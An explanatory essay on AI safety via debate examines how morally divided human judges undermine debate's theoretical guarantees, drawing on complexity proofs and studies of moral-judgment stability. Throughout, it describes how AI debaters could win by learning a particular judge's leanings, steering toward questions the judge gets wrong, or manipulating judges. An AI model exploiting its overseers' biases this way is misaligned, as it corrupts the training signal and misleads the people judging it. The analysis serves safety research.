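# How AI debaters can exploit disagreement among judges on questions of value

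## The debate game and why judges' verdicts vary

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides who won. Training then rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in a paper of the same name while working at OpenAI. Most experiments since then have used factual questions.

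A value dispute is a disagreement that would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. For example, two people may accept the same evidence about assisted dying and still differ over whether the law should allow it, because one gives more weight to personal choice and the other to protecting vulnerable patients. When a debate is about a value dispute, the verdict depends partly on who is judging. A debater that can predict a judge's leaning (her stable tendency to favour one side, or one kind of consideration, before she hears the debate) may win more votes by fitting its case to her than by arguing better. How much it can gain depends on why verdicts vary. The same judge may vote differently on different days by chance, or different judges may hold lasting and opposed views. A debater can learn something useful about a particular judge only if the differences are lasting.

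### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate to fill a gap in existing training methods. For an easy task, a person can demonstrate the behaviour she wants. For a harder task, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, she can't demonstrate the behaviour but can tell a good attempt from a bad one. On still harder tasks, she can't judge the result either, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for her to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the first system's reply. In a debate, the two systems continue this exchange until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

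Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The original rules allow both debaters to give the same answer, but in their experiments Irving and colleagues assigned the truth to one side and a lie to the other.

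The running example is a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches, prices or jet lag, but on this theory she does not need to, because a strong debater would have raised any of those points if it led to a win. One path through the tree of possible arguments is therefore evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice can learn something about which opening move was better from a single game of Go between strong players.

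Training would use self-play, the technique used to train the strongest Go and chess programs. The same neural network plays both sides, so the debaters stay evenly matched and each faces a stronger opponent as the network improves.

A result from complexity theory supports the idea. It models the judge as a fast algorithm H that takes in a debate and outputs 1 or 0. In a debate on question q, with one statement x from the first side and one reply y from the second, the first side can force a win exactly when there is some x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Many of these appear to be far beyond what H could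 settle alone. The proof requires H to be a fixed function, so the same debate always gets the same verdict, and the formula has no variable for who is judging.

With human judges, the method depends on an empirical premise that Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, they hope both debaters will settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Their one machine experiment gave the premise some support in a very simple setting. A neural network judge that saw only six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false label in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. Later experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, the baseline in *Debate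 Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where a single expert argues for one answer without an opponent. Any advantage of debate then measures what the opponent contributes.

Under these rules a debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. Its expected reward is

P(judge j votes for this debater | question, answers, statements),

where j is whoever happens to be judging. Truth does not appear in the expression. It affects the reward only as far as true statements make j's vote more likely. Irving and colleagues conceded that training AI systems to be maximally convincing sounds like training them to deceive. Their reply was that the opponent gains by exposing a deception, and that paying both debaters for honesty would make things worse: the trainers have no independent measure of honesty, so the two could collude on consistent lies. This reply depends on how j responds when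 the opponent exposes something. It also leaves out the case where there is no lie to expose, and each debater is offering j sincere-sounding reasons of the kind she already likes.

### Three assumptions about the judge

A person can stand in for the function H only if she reports what she concludes, would reach the same conclusion if she judged the same debate again, and reaches conclusions that match the right answer. The phrase "a consistent, honest judge" combines these three conditions, but in a value dispute a judge can meet some of them without meeting the others.

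The assumption that judges honestly report which debater they found more convincing may fail, because a judge who knows that her verdicts train an AI system has a reason to vote strategically. She may think the debater defending a strict immigration policy argued better, but vote against that debater because she does not want future systems to argue for the policy. The suggested instruction to reward the most useful true statement directs her to the arguments, but "useful" leaves room for her politics. Honest reporting also does not remove a judge's leanings, since a judge with a strong prior view meets the assumption if she sincerely reports that she found her own side more convincing.

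A sincere judge who sees strong considerations on both sides may decide the same debate one way on Monday and the other way on Thursday. A judge whose verdict on the same debate varies by chance is called a stochastic judge. Her inconsistency makes the training signal noisier, but if she is equally inconsistent whatever the debaters say, neither debater can learn to exploit it.

Accuracy is the hardest of the three assumptions to apply to questions of value, since it presupposes a right answer. If moral questions have right answers that are the same for everybody, some judges in a divided group are wrong. Irving and Amanda Askell took a different approach in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which called for experiments on human judges. They defined the target roughly as the answer a person would give after having her biases pointed out, with all relevant knowledge and unlimited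 time to think, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They expected individuals and cultures to still disagree about good and bad actions in that state. Under this definition, two judges can each report honestly, repeat her own answers exactly and be right by her own reflective standard, but vote for opposite sides. Each judge satisfies all three assumptions, but no single function H describes them both. Judges who differ in such stable ways are called heterogeneous judges.

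In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues granted that someone might reasonably expect debate to work for telling a cat from a dog in a hidden photograph but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether arguments could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with, and suggested picking a subject on which people's unaided answers show bias and testing whether longer debates reduce it. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They thought skilled debaters would probably learn to influence this bias, which would help if it is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise.

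Most of their remedies treat differences between judges as differences in skill. They proposed taking a majority vote of several judges, training judges, and giving more weight to the better ones, who might be identified by comparing their verdicts with the majority's. This is sensible in a dispute about facts. In a value dispute, weighting judges this way would reduce the influence of anyone with a minority view, however carefully she had listened. Their suggestion to find out which questions people cannot confidently judge, and to treat debates on those with caution, fits value disputes better.

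Irving and Askell said more about disagreement but mostly set it aside. They wrote about alignment with one individual's values because the problem is already hard for a single person. They described debate as an amplifier. A judge who corrects her biases once a debater reveals them could reach less biased verdicts than she would alone. A judge who welcomes statements that reinforce a bias could reach more biased ones, and a debater's best strategy against her might be quite malicious. They suspected that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but admitted that this was only intuition.

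They offered inaction as a fallback for disagreements that reflection cannot resolve. An AI system that recognises such a disagreement can choose an action acceptable to all sides or hand the matter back to people. The debate game allows for this in principle, since under the 2018 rules judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. A debater could likewise argue that the answer to a question depends on contested values. The judge again decides whether that argument wins, and a judge with a firm view of the answer has little reason to prefer a debater who calls the question open.

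Most of the evidence on debate comes from factual questions, partly because experimenters can measure success only if they know the right answer independently of the debate. Such answers are hard to find on subjects where people disagree deeply.

### Chance variation and stable disagreement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, developed a vocabulary for variation between judgments in a 2021 book. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article applying it to cancer treatment, gives the arithmetic. Bias is the average error and noise is the variability of errors, and

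mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Noise across a whole group of judges then splits into

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

Level noise is a consistent difference between judges across all cases, as when one oncologist always marks out a larger area for radiation than another, or one court is harsher than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular kinds of case. It includes occasion noise, which is variation in one judge from one time to another because of fatigue, mood or time pressure. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that criminal sentences can vary with the outside temperature.

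In a debate, level noise would mean that one judge sides with the more permissive answer more often than another across all topics. A lasting pattern difference would mean that one judge sides with personal liberty on assisted dying and against it on gun ownership, while a colleague does the reverse. Both make the judges heterogeneous, whereas occasion noise makes an individual judge stochastic.

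The scheme needs one adjustment for value disputes, because its bias term cannot be computed without an agreed true value. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of the medical literature, distinguishes predictive judgments, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, which cannot be compared with one. The variation between and within judges can still be measured from the votes alone. But Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be identical, and it is far from obvious that two people with different values ought to reach the same verdict on assisted dying. Whether or not the variation counts as noise, it matters to a debater whether it is tied to particular judges.

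Suppose the judge of a debate on a yes-or-no question could come from either of two pools. In pool A, every judge votes yes with probability 0.6 each time, independently of her earlier votes. In pool B, 60% of the judges always vote yes and 40% always vote no. For simplicity, the arguments have no effect on the vote.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly drawn judge votes yes | 60% | 60% |
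| Two different judges agree | 52% | 52% |
| One judge, asked twice, agrees with herself | 52% | 100% |
| Debater wins if it picks its side without knowing the judge | 60% | 60% |
| Debater wins if it picks its side knowing the judge | 60% | 100% |

The 52% figure is the chance of two yes votes or two no votes, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4. In pool A it applies to any two verdicts, whether they come from one judge or two, but in pool B it applies only to verdicts from two different judges. A thousand judges voting once each would therefore produce roughly 600 yes votes and 400 no votes in either pool, so telling the pools apart requires asking the same judges again.

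In pool A, a debater free to choose its side should argue for yes no matter who is judging, so knowing the judge's name doesn't help it. In pool B, knowing the name raises its chance of winning from 60% to 100%. In a more realistic version of pool B, where each judge responds to different arguments, even a debater with an assigned side could use the name to choose arguments that this judge responds to. Later formal versions of debate allow for a judge who answers at random, which describes pool A but not pool B.

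Real pools lie between the two. Suppose each judge has a fixed probability of voting yes, with mean m and variance v across the pool. Two different judges, voting independently, agree with probability 1 − 2m(1 − m). A judge who votes twice agrees with herself with probability 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2v. The difference is 2v, which is zero in pool A and 0.48 in pool B. Dividing v by m(1 − m) gives the share of the total variation that comes from stable differences between judges. This ratio equals the correlation between one judge's first and second verdicts.

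The usual way of collecting verdicts hides this. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be scarce, so they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most debates. If the model were trained on votes without the judges' identities, it would learn the same number, 0.6, from pool A as from pool B. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) ran into a related difficulty when it compared three inexpensive AI judges with human users who had each cast one vote on a pair of AI responses. In the 2,351 comparisons where all three AI judges picked a winner, all three contradicted the human 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. The AI judges may share a bias, or some of the users may have cast votes that most readers would reject. One vote per comparison is not enough to tell which.

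### How stable people's moral verdicts are

Several research groups have asked people the same moral question more than once. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can cause one death to save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should act, then did so again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, the same as in an earlier study with a similar design. If weekly fluctuations are independent of a person's usual view, about two thirds of the variation between people on a given dilemma was stable and one third changed from week to week.

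On average, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale between sessions, from "should" to "should not" or back, and these were large moves of about three and a half points. Few of these reversals seem to have come from reflection. Only 16% of the people who completed a third session said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for under a fifth of the reversals. People who had reversed once were also more likely to reverse again the following week, whereas someone persuaded by a reason would be expected to keep their new view. Yet 46% of participants did not reverse on any of the six dilemmas between the first two sessions. Many people in the sample seem to hold fixed views on most dilemmas and waver on one or two.

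Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, come closer to the two-pool example because they recorded yes-or-no choices repeatedly. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six of the pairs were repeated twice in every session, with the order of patients and details shuffled, and 52 people gave enough answers for the analysis. In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The choices split almost evenly, 52.9% to 47.1%.

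A single round of voting on that pair would look like a coin toss, since knowing the overall split would let someone predict only about 53% of the choices. But participants made their own more frequent choice 86.4% of the time on average. If everyone had been tossing the same nearly fair coin, that figure would have been around 60%, because even a fair coin usually lands more often on one side in ten or twenty tosses. On this question the group was much closer to pool B than to pool A, but it was still a mixture: 15 participants always made the same choice, while four were close to an even split.

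Another analysis in the same work casts doubt on how stable the differences between people are. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed 79.6% of the time, and models of different people 73.4%, a gap of only about six points. Part of the explanation may be that nearly everyone agrees on many of the possible pairs. The method also makes stability harder to detect, because the same-person comparison used models fitted to a single session of 60 choices, while the between-person comparison used all of each person's sessions. Even a simulated participant who always followed one rule reached only 88.6% agreement with herself. The small gap is a reason not to treat each person as a fixed type across all cases, but it does not undo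 the finding on the contested pair, which did not depend on a model.

In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, over three to five sessions. People changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They wavered most when their own weighting of the patients' features made the two nearly equal. The same case can therefore be a toss-up for one judge and settled for another, so whether a judge is stochastic or stable also depends on the question.

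Information about a particular judge may help a debater predict that judge's choices, especially if those choices are stable. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each participant's choices, and in one type of model the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Models fitted to one person's choices also did better than a model trained on everyone's choices together, although the two kinds of model differed in design as well as in data.

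These participants were online volunteers deciding hypothetical cases, often within ten seconds. None of them read a debate before choosing, and a good argument might change views that were steady when unchallenged. The studies also cover only days or weeks, and opinions may change more over years.

AI judges appear to have much less occasion noise. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) asked an AI judge three separate times whether a response met a given medical or scientific criterion, and all three verdicts matched in 96.19% of cases. Such criteria are mostly factual, and the figure might be lower for moral questions. If it held there too, an AI judge would behave almost like a single member of pool B, and any leaning it had would show up in nearly every verdict. A debater trained against it over thousands of debates would have plenty of chances to learn that leaning.

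## Why debate theory's guarantees fail when judges are morally divided

The 2018 proof treated the judge as a fixed function, so it did not cover verdicts that vary. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allowed people's answers to vary by chance and proved that an honest debater still has the better odds. This theorem does not extend to judges who hold firm, opposed views, because it rests on assumptions that moral division violates.

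### A protocol for answers that vary by chance

Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with a language model that drafts a long legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and people must judge whether it is. Paying an expert to read a whole contract for each training example would cost far too much. They wanted a debate in which people check a small, fixed number of passages, however long the contract is. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the verifier, which runs the debate and consults people, needs much less.

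In the formal model, a human oracle stands for human judgment. It answers a yes-or-no question with yes with some probability, drawing a fresh answer each time. A procedure M is a set of instructions that would settle the main question if someone carried it out in full, consulting the oracle wherever a step calls for judgment. For example, to learn whether caffeine helps students learn, a researcher could find the relevant studies, ask the oracle whether each has a clear methodological flaw, drop those that do, and run a statistical analysis on the rest. Because the oracle's answers vary, so does M's final answer. In the model, the right answer is yes if M would end in yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3.

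Debater A claims the answer is yes, and debater B disputes it. They go through M one step at a time while A keeps a record.

1. A states the probability that the next entry in the record is a yes, given the earlier entries it depends on. If the step consults the oracle, this is the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from an isolated copy of the other. They add the two numbers and keep the fractional part, so neither side can steer the result. A records a yes if the result is no larger than the stated probability, and a no otherwise.
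3. B can stop the debate at any step by claiming that A's probability is wrong.
4. If B stops the debate, the verifier puts the disputed question to the oracle many times. A wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to the probability it stated, and otherwise B wins.
5. If B never stops the debate, the last entry in the record decides it.

Suppose A leaves out a caffeine study and says there is a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the verifier asks human raters about that one study, and A wins if about three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

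Small errors can pile up in this process. A debater that shades every probability by less than the verifier can detect might, over thousands of steps, reverse the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that M is K-Lipschitz, which limits how far small changes in the oracle can move the result. If O is the human oracle and O′ is any other oracle, then on every input

|P(M ends in yes with O) − P(M ends in yes with O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question).

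If each answer's probability changes by at most one percentage point, the chance that M ends in yes changes by less than K percentage points. K can be roughly as large as the number of steps, and then the protocol saves the verifier no work.

K also determines how closely the verifier has to check. The proof sets d to 150K, rounded up. The verifier collects 192d² × ln 100 answers, and A loses if its stated probability differs from the observed share by 1/(4d) or more. With K = 1, the verifier needs about 20 million answers and the tolerance is 1/600. The number of answers is small in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but nobody could run the protocol with these constants.

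The theorem then gives two bounds, known in complexity theory as completeness and soundness. If the right answer is yes, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power (completeness). If the right answer is no, a dishonest A wins against an honest B with probability at most 2/5 (soundness). These bounds are weaker than the original 2/3 and 1/3 because the proof allows for shading and unlucky samples. For completeness, subtracting 1/150 from 2/3 and multiplying twice by 49/50 leaves about 0.634, which is above 3/5. For soundness, 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 is exactly 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. With 101 independent repetitions, a 60% chance of winning becomes about 98%.

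During training, only the verifier consults actual people. The debaters predict what people would say, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes AI systems can simulate human judgments very accurately on any question. A system that predicts people in general this well could probably learn to predict particular people too.

### What prover-estimator debate changes

In the 2023 protocol, A has to write out the whole argument. The debaters would do less work if they broke a claim into sub-claims and pursued only one of them, but this creates the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can split an easy question into sub-claims so hard that neither side can find the false one. For instance, A may claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range is empty. Both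 debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but B has no efficient way to find the range that contains a factor.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, a corrected version of work first posted in 2025) relieves B of the search. A, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims, and B, the estimator, gives a probability for each. A then chooses which sub-claim to pursue and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. A earns a reward only if it gets the direction right. At the last level, human judgment settles the matter. But this method requires A's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't have a large effect on the truth of the claim.

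This protocol handles disagreement among judges less well than the 2023 one, since its human oracle is again a fixed function that gives each question one answer. The paper leaves systematic human error to later work. The 2023 theorem is therefore the better one to test against a divided pool. Applied to a moral question, it amounts to this argument:

1. The right answer is whatever M returns when it consults the human oracle.
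2. M returns that answer with a clear margin, above 2/3 or below 1/3.
3. Each reply from the oracle is independent of the others.
4. The oracle is rarely wrong in a systematic way.
5. So an honest debater wins more often than a dishonest one, and training on the verdicts favours right answers.

The theorem states the first three premises explicitly. The fourth is needed to infer what is right from what the procedure returns, if the two can differ.

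### Whose answers define the right one

The first premise is modest for the caffeine question, because a full check by competent people is about the best standard anyone has for whether a study is flawed. For assisted dying, the standard depends on the judge. M may end in yes if the judge answering its questions puts personal choice first, and in no if the judge puts protecting vulnerable patients first. The theorem applies to each judge separately, so an honest debater has the advantage in both debates while defending opposite answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into its definitions, under which every valid judge determines exactly one "true" answer to each question.

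If moral questions have answers that don't depend on any judge, the first premise is a substantial claim about how reliably people recognize those answers, and the theorem doesn't support it. If they have no such answers, the premise can be stipulated, but someone still has to specify whose judgment the oracle represents.

If the verifier puts each question to a panel of judges and treats the majority's answer as the oracle's, the oracle's answers can be inconsistent with each other even when each judge's are consistent. Suppose three judges agree that the law should allow assisted dying if and only if two conditions hold: a competent patient's request gives her a claim to help, and the remaining risk to vulnerable patients is acceptable.

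| | Patient has a claim to help | Risk is acceptable | Law should allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it isn't limited to majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no way of combining judgments always yields a consistent set while meeting certain minimal conditions, as they recount in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004). Roughly, the conditions are that the rule works for any consistent set of views, counts all judges equally and treats all propositions alike.

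List and Pettit were writing about group decisions, so applying their work to debate is an inference. Suppose A defends the claim that the law should allow assisted dying by splitting it into the two conditions. B contests one of them, and the panel votes on it. A wins 2–1 whichever condition B picks. But if the same panel votes on the original claim, A loses 2–1. Even though the judges' views stay the same, the result depends on whether they vote on the claim or on one of its conditions.

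The choice of sub-claim also matters if a single judge decides. Judge 2 rules for A on the patient's claim to help and for B on the risk, while judge 3 does the opposite. If the judge is drawn at random from the three and B doesn't know who was drawn, B wins one time in three whichever sub-claim it contests. If B knows the judge, it can contest the risk before judge 2 and the patient's claim before judge 3, and it wins two times in three.

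The recursive protocols assume a valid decomposition, one that returns the correct answer to a claim when given the correct answers to its parts. The rule "both conditions must hold" is a valid decomposition for each of the three judges but not for their majority, so the guarantee does not apply to the majority.

### Slim majorities and the required margin

Even a question with no parts may have no right answer in the theorem's sense. Suppose M asks one randomly drawn judge and reports her reply. In a pool split 60/40, M outputs yes 60% of the time, which is between the theorem's cutoffs of 1/3 and 2/3. For a 52/48 split, replacing 2/3 with 0.52 in the proof guarantees an honest debater only a (0.52 − 1/150) × (49/50)² chance of winning, or about 0.49.

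M can query more judges. If it takes the majority vote of 101 judges drawn independently from the 60/40 pool, the answer is yes about 98% of the time, well above the 2/3 margin. With the 52/48 pool, the answer is yes about 66% of the time, just short of 2/3. Twenty more judges would raise that above 2/3, and a total of 10,001 judges would raise it above 99.99%.

Adding judges can make the outcome of a vote more certain, but that certainty means less in a value dispute than in a factual one. If a question has a right answer and each judge is slightly more likely than not to find it, the majority vote of a large pool is good evidence of the truth, which is the usual argument for juries. If the pool is split over values, a larger vote shows only which side has more members, and it makes a 52/48 division look as settled as a unanimous one.

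A larger panel also makes the procedure more sensitive to small shifts in opinion. When the pool of judges is close to evenly split, a one-point shift changes the probability that a majority of 101 judges will favor a given answer by about eight points, so K is about 8 instead of 1. The verifier's quota in a challenge grows with the square of K, so it rises from 20 million answers to about 1.3 billion.

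More recent protocols exclude slim majorities by design. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice supports a claim with a set of sub-claims. Bob can either pick one to examine or show that the set is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. The paper's example is a claim that is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do and the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported paper by checking one at random from those she cites. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper is enough to overturn it and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding the error, so the rules let him reject her argument.

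The same arithmetic applies if each sub-claim is "this judge endorses the proposal". When a share s of a large pool says yes, the sensitivity is ρ = s / (s − 1/2), which is 4 for a two-thirds majority, 6 for a 60/40 split and 26 for a 52/48 split. Bob's guaranteed chance of exposing a false claim falls to 1/ρ^d after d levels of argument. After five levels, it is about one in a thousand for the two-thirds majority and one in twelve million for the 52/48 split. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgment as a black box it can only query. A debater who truthfully reports a 52% majority in favour would lose under any reasonable limit on ρ.

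In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) defend a similar condition for a method with a single AI system and no opponent. The output should stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers change, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could flip would mean little. They suggest rephrasing the question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Both measures help when answers vary because of mistakes, but when 52% of people favour a proposal and 48% oppose it, the answer stays fragile however carefully the question is asked.

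### When one judge answers every question

The third premise is that the oracle's replies are independent, even when somebody repeats the same question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) specifies this for its version of the model. The premise is easy to overlook because the theory states it as a property of the oracle, not as an instruction about whom to ask. Real replies are independent if each comes from a different person drawn at random, or from people who effectively answer at random each time, but not if one person with settled views answers repeatedly.

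The 98% figure for 101 judges depends on drawing a judge independently for each query. Suppose instead that one judge, drawn at random from a 60/40 pool of fixed votes like pool B in the earlier example, answers all 101 queries. She gives the same answer every time, so the majority is yes only if she belongs to the 60%. The chance of a yes therefore stays at 60%, which is again below the margin.

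The effect is worse when B stops the debate. Suppose A honestly states that a person drawn from the pool would say yes with probability 0.6, and the verifier puts every repetition of the question to one judge. The share of yes answers will be either 100% or 0%. Both are far outside a tolerance of one part in 600, so an honest A loses every time B stops the debate. To avoid losing, A would have to know who is judging and state a probability of 1 or 0 to match that judge's answer. The rule therefore rewards accuracy about one judge instead of the intended accuracy about people in general.

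Spreading the work over a small team does not fix this. If 20 raters with fixed views share the millions of queries, the verifier effectively gets only 20 independent answers. The share of yes votes among 20 people drawn from a 60/40 pool typically differs from the true share by about 11 percentage points, or about 66 times the tolerance. Real judges' answers are partly stable and partly random, but the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues recorded were steady enough that repeated answers from one person would be far from independent.

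Fixing the judge in advance and treating her as the oracle can restore independence. Any remaining inconsistency in her answers is then occasion noise, meaning variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to the next, which the theorem was designed to handle. But the guarantee covers only what this judge would conclude, and the debaters know who she is.

### Rare errors in unknown places

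The 2023 theorem allows for noise but leaves open what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) proposes a model of this case. A human, H, takes a question and returns an answer that may vary by chance. The model assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

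To make a debate safe under this assumption, Irving adds a rule called "Bob rejection". Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob picks a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of μ. Whenever the debate asks H a question in the set, Bob may replace H's answer with any he likes. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of replacements. If the questions H gets wrong make up no more than ε of μ, H's errors can't make a false claim win, because an honest Bob could have corrected them all.

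Nobody could write down such a set question by question, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, named Cliff. The verifier can ask Cliff whether he rejects a given question. Cliff returns to the same frozen state after each question, so he can't adjust his answers as the debate unfolds. The verifier samples questions from μ to check that Cliff does not reject too many.

Irving points out that much depends on the choice of μ, which could be the mix of questions people normally face or the mix that trained debaters end up putting to them. The two can differ greatly. Debaters might steer towards unusual questions that people usually get wrong, even if such questions rarely come up in ordinary life. On moral topics, a debater has a reason to steer towards questions that the judge's leaning will decide in its favour.

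Commenting on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no ground-truth answers to compare with the human ones. Irving replied that more resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and time, sometimes produce more accurate answers. Comparing those with ordinary answers gives some information about ε, provided that μ is known, which is hard. Alternatively, developers can raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task, then lower it a little. Irving called this second option "not amazing", since it sets ε by what is competitive and not by what is safe.

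The first reply works less well on value disputes. A team with more time will make fewer factual mistakes about assisted dying, but its verdict will still depend on whether its members mostly favour personal choice or the protection of the vulnerable. The second reply requires some independent sign of progress. In a research project, successful experiments can provide one, but it is unclear what would do so for a moral question.

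Disagreement between judges puts a lower bound on ε. If two judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong on at most a fraction ε of them, they can differ on at most 2ε. So if they differ on 20% of questions, at least one of them is wrong on at least 10%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the right answers, only assuming that each question has one. Disagreement gives no upper bound, however, because two judges who always agree may be wrong on the same questions.

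Wei Dai raised a second difficulty, which Irving's reply did not address. If Bob chooses which answers to replace after seeing the topic, he can concentrate them all on that topic. Questions about assisted dying are a very small share of all the questions people are asked, so Bob could replace every answer that bears on the subject and stay within ε. Alice would then lose whether she argued for legalisation or against it. That might be acceptable for a value dispute, because it amounts to refusing to let the debate settle the matter, but it does not guarantee that the right side wins.

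Lechner and colleagues provide some formal evidence on what happens in training when wrong verdicts are more common than assumed. They study debaters who start without knowing the judge's standard and must learn it from her verdicts. They write d for the largest number of wrong answers that the best deterministic learner can be forced to give when every verdict is correct. In some problems, k wrong verdicts force every learner into a number of wrong answers proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate can settle at the error rate of the feedback. Lechner and colleagues also give a learning method that makes at most 16kd wrong answers on average. That bound is informative only if fewer than one verdict in 16d is wrong, or about 6% when d is 1. If judges are drawn at random from a pool split 60/40 and the majority sets the standard, 40% of verdicts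 are wrong by that standard. These results assume that the debaters cooperate, so the damage does not depend on anyone trying to exploit the judge.

A debater trying to win may also cause errors. Another commenter on Irving's post, RogerDearnaley, noted that some causes of human error produce mostly random mistakes, whereas manipulation can produce directed and predictable ones. The opponent can point out the manipulation, but exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes. A judge who shares the value an argument appeals to may not see a flaw in it.

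### Asking what share of judges would agree

A defender of debate can answer most of these difficulties by changing the question from "Should the law allow assisted dying?" to "What share of judges would say that the law should allow assisted dying?" The 2023 protocol already includes a way to test answers to such questions. In the caffeine example, A's claim that a person would find a flaw with probability 3/4 was a claim about the share of raters who would agree, and the verifier tested it by asking raters.

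The new question has a right answer that people on both sides of the moral dispute can accept. Divided opinion no longer counts as an error or a lack of margin, since 52% is as good an answer as 95%. If the verifier draws a new judge at random for every reply, the replies are independent. A rough answer doesn't require the proof's quotas, since about 370 judges are enough to measure a 60% share to within five percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Wei Dai's objection loses much of its force because a survey supplies the ground truth. A debater also gains little by learning one judge's opinions if hundreds of others will be asked.

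The change leaves the original question unanswered. A correct report that 60% of a pool favours assisted dying doesn't establish whether the 60% are right, and an AI system trained on such reports learns to predict opinion. Somebody still has to decide what to do with the number, including how much protection the other 40% should get. Somebody also has to choose the pool, since doctors, disabled people and the general public may support assisted dying at different rates, and the protocol can't determine which group's rate matters.

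The share of judges who agree also depends on what they read first. In the caffeine example, A supplies the explanation of why it dropped a study, and on a moral question such an explanation may change the reader's mind. The debaters would then partly determine the figure they are supposed to report. Holland and colleagues argue that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true things to say and how to frame them. Asking what share would agree after full reflection avoids this problem in principle and is closer to the target that Irving and Askell set, but no verifier can poll people who have fully reflected.

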